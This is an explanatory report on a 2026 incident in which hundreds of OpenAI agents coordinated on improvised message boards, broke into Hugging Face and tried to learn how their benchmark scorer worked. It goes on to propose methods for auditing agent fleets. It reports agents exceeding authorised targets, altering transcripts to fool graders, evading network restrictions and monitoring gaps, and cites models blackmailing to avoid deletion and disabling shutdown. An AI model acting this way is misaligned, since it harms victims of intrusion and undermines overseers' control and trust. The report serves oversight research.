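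Hugging Face also found a "command-and-control" system that kept moving between public services. In computer security, this term means a channel through which intruders send instructions to machines they have taken over. The term could mislead someone looking for central control of the agents, because a group without a commander can have such a system. In OpenAI's account, the agents used the channel to direct Hugging Face's machines, and several agents could use it.

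On 27 July, after OpenAI had admitted its part, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had by then recovered about 17,600 actions, and still referred to "the agent" in the singular. It inferred that this agent had guessed Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and had broken in to steal them.

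HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* likewise describes a single autonomous agent that was trying to get the solution to its test. HiddenLayer, a security company, examined over 500 files that the attackers left in public repositories. But it wrote its analysis as a companion to Hugging Face's timeline, so their agreement adds little independent support.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

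The inside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came on 26 August from two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They used about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

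OpenAI's agents installed software through a shared service, and an agent that took the name PHASEONE10841 noticed that others were using it too. After hours of work it had concluded that its task was impossible, so it started the board by leaving a message on the service asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Although PHASEONE10841 could see every message, it apparently believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and did not fully realise that they were following its example.

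In other cases, agents did have the same idea separately. On the evening of 9 July, one agent found the main list of messages too long and set up a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent set up a mailbox for the same reason, apparently without knowing about the first. A third agent later inspected someone else's mailbox and decided to copy the convention. An observer who saw only the list of mailboxes would probably have inferred that a single invention had spread. An observer who could also read the agents' reasoning could distinguish the two inventions, both prompted by the long message list, from the later copying.

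The impossible tasks were a common cause too. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

The agents also had the same training. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It later found that the model had sometimes used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared service after an outage, which erased an earlier board. By the end of 8 July, agents had started two new ones, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. A shared disposition and problem were apparently enough to make the agents look for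 each other, but what they did next depended on contact between them.

Hugging Face could not see most of this. The 17,600 actions it recovered average only about 25 for each of the 700 agents, and some agents may have helped only with preparations elsewhere. The agents shared stolen credentials and tools through the board and used the same hijacked third-party machine as a staging post. A single agent moving repeatedly between sandboxes might have left much the same traces.

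### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The accounts also differ on what the agents wanted. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them hoped to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. The agents had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and believed the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. But OpenAI had not set up such a check.

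The strongest evidence for this motive is that, within hours of the board's creation, the agents had found a general way to work out the flag for any task. They therefore had little reason to steal flags, but they did have a reason to find out how to get them past the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues also had a language model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in finding a solution or records of other attempts. The model labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

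| Account | Evidence | Who attacked | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Over 17,000 logged events | An "autonomous agent framework", model unknown | Not given |
| Hugging Face, 27 July, quoted by Schneier | About 17,600 recovered actions | "The agent" in OpenAI's evaluation | To steal the solutions |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | About 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files | About 700 agents | To learn how the scorer worked |
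| OpenAI, 26 August | Its own systems' records and the agents' reasoning | An "automated agent collective" | To find or steal the solutions |

The agents' outward actions fit either aim. For example, OpenAI reports that they downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Such files might contain solutions or records that reveal how a scorer works. Hugging Face could see what the agents took but had no way to know what they hoped to do with it.

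### How much one coordinator controlled

One agent took on much of the role of leader on the board, though nobody appointed it. It arrived about ten hours after the founder's first message, with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which also called itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix that OpenAI has redacted. The newcomer reasoned that agents were duplicating each other's work and that it should find a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself. Over the next few days it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

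During their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues thought that this leading coordinator's name, "PHASEONE", meant a phase of a project. They learned that it referred to an agent only on the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts. By then they had already studied the board's messages and the reasoning of about 285 agents.

The researchers estimate that the coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. If 500 active agents had all sent the same number, each would have sent 0.2 per cent, a fiftieth of the coordinator's overall 10 per cent. But other agents still sent about 90 per cent of the assignments. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to combine two ways of deciding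 which messages were assignments.

Agents often passed on parts of the work they received, so an agent's share of assignments does not show how far its influence reached. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that the researchers could trace back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true proportion could plausibly be from 15 to 50 per cent. The figure also counts any agent that received even one such task in several days of otherwise independent work.

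One of the coordinator's projects shows how delegation worked. Agent 49903 suggested that agents about to finish could leave behind a program to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers. Several tried it on 9 July, and then interest faded. The coordinator read their reports, revived the project and put a succession of agents in charge of it. These agents recruited volunteers near the end of their budgets. After many failures, one volunteer succeeded early on 11 July, with technical help from about half a dozen others. The coordinator had organised the project, but the idea and much of the technical work came from other agents.

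The same coordinator played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face. The board's founder had first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials, and an agent called 38148c found some on 10 July. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone. A third, MARB051, then abandoned its own project, sent out an alert and created a place on the board to organise the attack. Later that day, agents called JAN183411 and LILY began assigning other agents to "lanes" of the work.

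More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, only 25 appeared to be acting on an assignment or a division of labour. Most of the others seem to have read about the breakthrough and expected it to help. Hundreds of copies of the same model, with similar problems, read a public post and acted on it without a command to each one. An outsider who saw them turn to the same target within hours might well suspect an order.

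The group still had several coordinators. Each directed some agents for some of the time, and their importance changed with the project and the day. The group is best described as largely self-organised, with pockets of central control.

### Holds, vetoes and conflicts

The agents developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could claim a resource as its "owner", post HOLD to ask others not to touch it, or post VETO or STOP to block an action. Of the roughly 70,000 non-file messages that Wijk and colleagues could categorise, about 3,800 opened with terms like these or with words for assigning and claiming tasks. More than half of the 70,000 shared information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests.

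These proportions probably understate how much direction there was, because the researchers sorted messages by their opening words. In one message they quote, the coordinator assigned work but opened with a marker normally used for replies, so under this method the order would have counted as information.

Agents sometimes followed the rules carefully. In one team, agent B owned a shared file, which disappeared while B was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. D looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and took charge again.

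A veto could also restrain an agent. One agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Agent 38148c, which had helped start the attack on Hugging Face but held no appointed position, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The first agent apparently complied.

Other agents treated the rules as a formality. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and wanted to restore it at once and post a VETO. An agent waiting for an owner's decision noted that many others were ignoring the hold. Messages that looked like orders were therefore not always obeyed.

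Some agents did obey when coordinators and recruiters asked for volunteers to run experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks. One agreed, then tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer weighed its remaining budget against the benefit to the group and appears to have gone ahead. Its reasoning included the remark "We should obey collective", which suggests that it saw the authority as belonging to the group and not to one commander.

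Since anyone could post under any name, the agents could not always tell who was giving an order. On 13 July, one of them admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, so that others could check that each came from the holder of a particular key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

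### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that a language model had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply. This resembles a removal experiment, and one might conclude that the group had depended on its coordinators.

The evidence for that is weak, because many ordinary members stopped too. If 300 of 500 agents stop and the other 200 carry on as before, traffic falls by 60 per cent, whether or not any of the 300 had been giving orders. To detect dependence, one would have to compare each surviving agent's activity or effectiveness before and after the others stopped, particularly for agents that had been taking orders from a lost coordinator. Wijk and colleagues do not report this comparison.

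The surviving agents had other reasons to lose interest. The attack had produced little that would help them trick the scorer, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out those that remained. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped together. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that point.

There are also signs that the group could replace its coordinators. An agent called CDA23 was directing others on 13 July, and that day agents obtained administrator access to OpenAI's shared software service. So the agents could still complete a difficult project after all eleven attack coordinators were gone. This doesn't show how much the loss slowed them down, and some coordinators of other projects may have survived.

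### What OpenAI knew and what it reported

OpenAI had access to the inside records but took weeks to recognise what they meant. According to OpenAI, a security alert on 27 June led its staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared software service as a message board. The responders decided they did not need to stop the run. During the outage in early July, the incident-response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

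On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When OpenAI passed the credentials on, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. The software developer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, calls this his favourite detail.

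Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's software service and the external account that the agents used for storage. The name was a clue to where the agents were running, but on its own it could have belonged to another company whose systems the attackers had hijacked. The matching credentials and storage account made the connection to OpenAI much firmer, and finding the match required records from both companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

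The agents' instructions help to show that the agents themselves chose the attack as a way to reach a goal a human had chosen, passing the test. OpenAI had set the tasks and told the agents to use only the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

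OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of successful steps inside Hugging Face to "an instance" of the research model, whereas the METR and Redwood account by Wijk and colleagues credits different agents with the first two breakthroughs. Part of the difference may come from how agents are counted. Wijk and colleagues' figure of 700 includes agents that only did supporting work, such as searching for credentials, so a few agents may have carried out most of the intrusion itself. Hugging Face's singular "agent" would then be closer to the truth than the figure of 700 suggests. OpenAI's narrative does not identify the coordinators or estimate how much any of them controlled.

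The two reports also give different accounts of the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make the record of a command differ from what the computer did, and had altered at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts this way. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers received, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

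### Another board, on a public wiki

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues described a group of agents they had studied entirely from outside. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports roughly 18,000 posts, mostly on a German wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were answering timed questions that required looking things up online, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways round their restrictions.

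The researchers infer that the agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, and that they had found a way to post on the wiki through their reading tools. The first successful post dates from 24 May, and activity jumped on 16 June, when the agents began to address each other directly. On 20 June, one agent posted a method for getting round a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. These public posts are good evidence that the agents were in contact, although the second agent could have been wrong that the method worked.

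An agent's claim to come from OpenAI is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can type it. The visits to the wiki are better evidence. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared there on 21 June, and 33 visited on 26 June. People at OpenAI would have had little reason to visit such an obscure site unless they had found a connection with their own agents.

The agents abruptly stopped posting on 22 June, the day after the first of those visits, and returned only on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had probably intervened. The timing supports this, but the run might also have been due to end that day. An outsider who sees a group fall silent has the same difficulty explaining why as the METR and Redwood researchers had with the agents that stopped on 12 July.

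Von Arx and colleagues judge that the wiki agents were probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The facts they report fit that judgement, since the wiki agents had a different kind of task and a different meeting place, and almost all their activity ended more than two weeks before the Hugging Face agents set up their board. However, similar training could have produced both groups without any contact between them. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face incident had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

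Two similar prefixes had separate explanations, but an observer could easily mistake them for a shared code. A wiki agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it gave a backup page a name starting with "ZZZ" to make it last longer. The agents on the other board began their messages with "zz", probably because their software listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages at the top.

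collusion.wiki is explicit about what the researchers could not see. They had no access to the agents' private reasoning, which they expected to reveal much more about motives and strategy. They did not know whether the task was part of training or testing, and some deleted pages were beyond recovery. They recovered a large number of messages, but without the agents' instructions they could not check whether anyone at OpenAI had arranged any of the cooperation.

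### How far to trust the inside account

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their first sets of transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. When they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three. After OpenAI supplied a larger set, they could link 99 of 100 messages of all kinds to an agent or to a program that an agent had written. The final account therefore draws on nearly all the agents that used the main board, although many transcripts lack short stretches of activity.

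Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which was too much for the researchers to read. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They also warn that it may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were, which could directly affect the estimates of the coordinator's role. They did not have time to read much of its analysis of team structures.

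The timing of events is also uncertain. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates may be wrong by hours. The estimates are accurate enough for following a project over several days, but would often be too coarse to show which of two agents acted first when they replied to each other within seconds.

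The altered transcripts are a smaller problem for the main findings. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The researchers might have missed more skilful alterations. But the board's messages are a partly separate record, so to hide a large project, an agent would have had to falsify both the transcripts and the messages.

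A more general objection to OpenAI's terms is that the company under investigation set the limits of the inquiry. It agreed seven questions with the researchers and chose the period from 26 June to 13 July. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

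Wijk and colleagues answer part of this objection. They took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they say it had not, except where noted in the report. They also describe OpenAI as forthcoming, and it did give them much more data after they pointed out gaps. But they acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, and a reader cannot tell how much.

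Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. Von Arx and colleagues accuse OpenAI of noticing the wiki and saying nothing, and point out that neither of the August reports explicitly mentions it. The agreed dates largely explain the omission from the METR and Redwood report, because the wiki agents had almost stopped posting before 26 June, but they do not explain the omission from OpenAI's own report, which traces the agents' improvised communication back to May.

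## What an audit of an agent fleet would need

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could compare the agents' instructions with their messages and reasoning, which let them conclude that the agents themselves chose the attack. An auditor of another fleet would need similar records. The auditor would look for goals that nobody gave the agents, and for methods that the operator has forbidden or clearly would have forbidden. Asking whether the agents act on plans of their own would be too broad, because every useful agent makes some decisions for itself. An agent asked to make a website faster, for example, has to work out how, and few operators would object.

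An auditor can work through four checks:

1. **What did the operator assign?** The auditor collects every instruction that people gave the fleet, including permissions and later corrections, and lists the goals, tasks and prohibitions.
2. **What appeared later?** The auditor lists what the agents actually worked on and picks out whatever no instruction asked for or implied.
3. **Who first stated it?** The auditor looks for the earliest record of each new goal or task, in files and web pages the agents read as well as in their messages and reasoning.
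4. **How did it spread?** For each agent that took up the task, the auditor finds out whether another agent assigned it, whether the agent read about it, or whether it had the idea separately.

The second check depends most on judgement. An operator who writes "do whatever it takes" has arguably assigned almost anything, so two auditors should make the list separately and compare. They should also note when the operator learned of each new task, because an operator who reads an agent's proposal and lets the work continue has adopted the plan.

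### Tracing one task to its origin

Suppose that 40 agents maintain the software of an online shop, and an auditor finds that agent 31 has moved old customer orders to a storage service outside the company. The relevant records are:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The operator tells agent 1, the orchestrator, to make the search page faster and to keep customer data on the company's servers |
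| 09:20 | Agent 1 asks agent 7 to find out why search is slow, and agent 12 to write tests for the search page |
| 10:05 | Agent 7 saves a note in a shared folder, suggesting that search would be faster with old orders out of the main database |
| 10:12 | Agent 12 opens the note |
| 10:15 | Agent 12 asks agent 31 to move the old orders to an outside storage service |
| 10:40 | Agent 31 moves them |

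The auditor works backwards from agent 31, which acted on a request from agent 12. Agent 12 had been assigned to write tests, but it had opened agent 7's note three minutes before making the request. Agent 7 wrote the note while working on a task from agent 1, which was carrying out the operator's instruction. The goal of a faster search page therefore came from the operator, and the idea of taking old orders out of the database came from agent 7. The decision to send them outside the company, which broke the operator's rule, first appears in agent 12's request.

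Agent 12 may not have known about the rule, because agent 1 left it out when it passed on the work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, calls a harmful action misalignment if the AI system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. To tell which term fits agent 12's action, the auditor has to check everything agent 12 had read by 10:15.

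The earliest record of an idea is also not always its origin. If agent 12 had opened an engineer's old to-do list that proposed the same storage service, the idea would have come from a person, though not one instructing the fleet. And if agent 12's reasoning mentioned outside storage at 10:08, before it opened the note, the two agents probably came up with related ideas independently.

Sometimes a trace leads from harmless-looking agents to a person with a harmful plan. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking parts and give them to other copies of Claude. An auditor who examined one of those copies might find nothing wrong, but could follow the delegation links back to the group.

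Gaps in the records can break such a trace. The route from agent 31 back to the operator has four links. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, researchers who tested that system estimated that it could cover only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from the company's more powerful agents. If a fleet's logs had the same coverage and the gaps fell at random, an auditor could follow all four links in 32 to 78 per cent of cases.

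### Which records, and how far to trust them

An outsider can see few of the records that the four checks require:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who can see it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the operator assigned | The operator | Far, if the operator keeps dated versions that nobody can edit |
| Messages | Who stated a task and who received it | Everyone, if public; otherwise the operator, if it logs the channel | Good evidence of contact, but agents may also use channels that nobody logs |
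| Delegation links | Which task led to which | Usually only the operator | Far, if software records each handover; otherwise the auditor has to infer them |
| Timing | What happened first | Outsiders for public actions, the operator for the rest | Far, if all the machines share a clock |
| Agent identities | Which agent did what | Outsiders see account names and addresses; the operator can match them to agents | Little for names that agents choose, more for identifiers that the operator issues |
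| Reasoning | Why an agent took up a task | The operator or the model's developer | A good source of explanations to test, but sometimes incomplete or misleading |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and operators store the inputs and outputs of every part of an agent, including the software that passes information between the model and its tools. The inputs include the web pages and files the agent reads. In the shop example, the record of agent 12 opening the note connects it with agent 7. Without that record, the auditor would know only that two agents had similar ideas ten minutes apart.

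An agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its aims, but Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that it does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite an experiment showing that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. An auditor should therefore check any explanation in the reasoning against what the agent did and, if possible, against reruns.

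Agents may also tamper with the records, as some did with their transcripts in July. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, accepts that current systems are still relatively bad at concealment and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence, but recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the recording systems as security-critical. One way to do this is to log network traffic and file changes from outside the agent's sandbox and compare them with its transcript.

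The test of OpenAI's monitoring shows why such protection matters. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

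Operators have reasons to alter records too, particularly if they could be liable for an instruction. An operator could give a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The third party would not learn the log's contents, but an auditor could later detect any change.

### Identifiers and how long to keep logs

Outsiders who notice an agent often cannot tell whose it is. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity on the public internet, includes an October 2026 entry about what may be agents searching historical newspapers in five archives. The entry's summary lists the model and the operator as unknown. Another entry from the same day names the models that tried to get round website restrictions during benchmark runs. Knowing the model narrows the search for the operator, but an auditor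 still needs to find the operator to obtain the agents' instructions.

Account names are a poor substitute for agent identifiers. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute was testing, used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. An auditor who treated each account as one agent would have attributed some agents' work to others. Signatures like the ones some of the July agents adopted solve only part of the problem, because they do not show that the operator authorised a message.

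Ezell and colleagues recommend storing identifiers for the user, the session and the model or component, along with times and locations. To make plans traceable, each agent would also need its own identifier, linked to the task or agent that started it. To protect the operator's privacy, an agent acting in public could carry a code that only the operator and authorised investigators could match to a person or company. Agents could still drop or copy the code to avoid detection, so a missing code would not rule out an agent's involvement.

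Logs also have to last until someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Approved customers could arrange for no storage. The researchers suggest a similar default period, with extensions for investigations and for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can spend money.

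Keeping logs for 30 days can be too short for auditing a fleet. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents were already leaving each other notes during training in May, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. If OpenAI had deleted its internal logs after 30 days, the May records would have been gone by then. After the incident, OpenAI promised to pause certain activity if its staff could not quickly explain a security alert, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Such a pause could help preserve evidence as well as prevent damage.

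### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues add that a draft code of practice called for these reports to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, though in August 2025 the EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis. A chain of events is close to what the third and fourth checks require. However, the system's provider must make the report, and a different company may run the fleet and hold the instructions and delegation links.

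Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that reporting incidents like OpenAI's was still voluntary in the United States. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say the legal requirements for reporting are insufficient, and argue that no agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate. They propose a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board that could compel documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Aircraft operators already have to preserve wreckage and records after an accident. A similar duty would be especially useful for agent fleets, because their logs may otherwise be deleted on schedule.

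Some other proposals concern who would do the auditing. In July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives proposed that independent auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce audit the security of the most powerful models (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies later signed an accord at the White House that committed them to external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

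### Experiments on a copy of the fleet

If the records leave the origin of a plan unclear, the operator can rerun events in a test copy with one thing changed. This works even when several architectures would produce the same behaviour if no one intervened. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, investigators need at least the saved transcript and a snapshot of the files. They cannot rewind outside services, but a language model might be able to simulate the replies.

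| Change | If the behaviour stops or shifts | If nothing changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a suspected coordinator | The others depended on it for this task | It was not needed, or another agent replaced it | The fleet also loses a worker |
| Delay a channel | The agents were responding to what arrived through it | They used another channel, or shared a common cause | Agents may give up waiting and do something else |
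| Change one agent's instructions | The old wording contributed to the behaviour | The behaviour probably has another source | Each new wording needs its own reruns |
| Run the agents in isolation | Contact was necessary | The same model, instructions and inputs may be enough | This also stops cooperation that the operator wants |

Pausing an agent can show that the others needed it without showing that it came up with the plan. In the shop, pausing agent 31 would stop the transfer, although agent 31 only carried out a request. The auditor should therefore also check whether the plan still appears in the other agents' messages. Pausing an ordinary agent with a similar workload would show how much of the effect comes from losing a worker.

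Delaying the notes gives more specific information. Suppose the shared folder shows each note ten minutes late. If agent 12's request then comes at about 10:25 instead of 10:15, agent 12 was probably responding to the note. If the request still comes at about 10:15, agent 12 got the idea elsewhere.

Changing an agent's instructions can help an auditor tell a mistake from defiance. The auditor could give agent 12 the rule that agent 1 left out. If agent 12 then keeps the orders on the company's servers, the incomplete handover likely caused the earlier transfers. If it still sends the orders outside, that is much stronger evidence that it is pursuing its own plan against the operator's wishes.

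*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes experiments in which small changes of this kind had large effects. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 per cent of runs when it faced deletion, but in only 18 per cent after researchers removed an instruction to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In another test, models disabled their shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Behaviour that looks like an agent's own plan can therefore depend heavily on a sentence a person wrote.

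Investigators can also vary a condition gradually. When Kimi K2 Thinking had to fix many errors before it could save its work, it bypassed the requirement in 13 per cent of runs. The rate fell steadily as researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggested that the model was avoiding the effort of fixing them. They found no substantial evidence that it was trying to hide what it was doing, though they accept that their test could have missed it.

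Running agents in isolation, with otherwise identical inputs, gives the baseline of separate copies described earlier. If agent 12 proposes outside storage just as often when it works alone without the note, it did not need the note to arrive at the idea.

These tests need many reruns because agents behave differently between runs. Suppose that unchanged copies of the fleet move the orders outside in 40 per cent of reruns, and copies with agent 12 paused do so in 10 per cent. With ten reruns of each kind, the auditor would typically see four cases against one. If the pause had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time. With 30 reruns of each kind, the auditor would typically see twelve cases against three, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time.

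Rerunning a fleet as expensive as Carlini's compiler project sixty times, at $20,000 a run, would cost $1.2 million. Starting each rerun from a state saved shortly before the disputed decision would cost much less. The copied fleet also needs stronger isolation than the original had, since the July attack began in a test environment. Agents may recognise that they are being tested, so failing to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence than reproducing it.

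### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 fleets, of which 1 per cent act on plans of their own. The test catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on their own plans | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not acting on their own plans | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are true. To make half of them true without missing more real cases, the auditor would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The number of alarms is also a poor guide to how common the problem is, because the test would still flag 500 fleets if none acted on its own plans.

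A second test of the same quality would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would keep 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77 per cent of the remaining alarms would be true. But both tests might make the same mistake, for example by treating identical file names from copies of one model as a sign of a shared plan, and the second would then remove few of the false alarms.

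Following up alarms could take an enormous amount of work. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack took three people six days on site. If each of the 585 alarms needed as much work, following them all up would take 10,530 working days, or about 48 years for one person. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that for single models, too, a flood of false alarms would make detailed investigation infeasible. It also lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation, but these are selected examples, so they do not give a false-alarm rate.

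Screening is much more reliable when there is already a reason for suspicion. Suppose that 30 per cent of the fleets linked to an unexplained break-in act on their own plans. Testing 100 such fleets in the same way would give 27 true alarms and between three and four false ones, so almost 90 per cent of the alarms would be true. This is a good reason to concentrate the most expensive investigations on serious incidents.

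### What METR and the Cooperative AI Foundation propose

METR proposed independent investigations on 28 July 2026 (METR, *Updates*), a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

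Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also examine whether agents deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for causes in training and check whether the company's planned fixes address them.

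Investigators would need complete transcripts or working copies of the environment, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved. They would search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see what changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts.

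The proposal goes further than the four checks because it includes finding out why an agent was disposed to have an idea. A trace that ends at agent 12 shows which agent first stated the plan, but earlier training may have made many copies likely to state it. The August inquiry by Wijk and colleagues covered much less than the proposal would require, because its terms excluded training and OpenAI's planned fixes, and the team could not run the main model.

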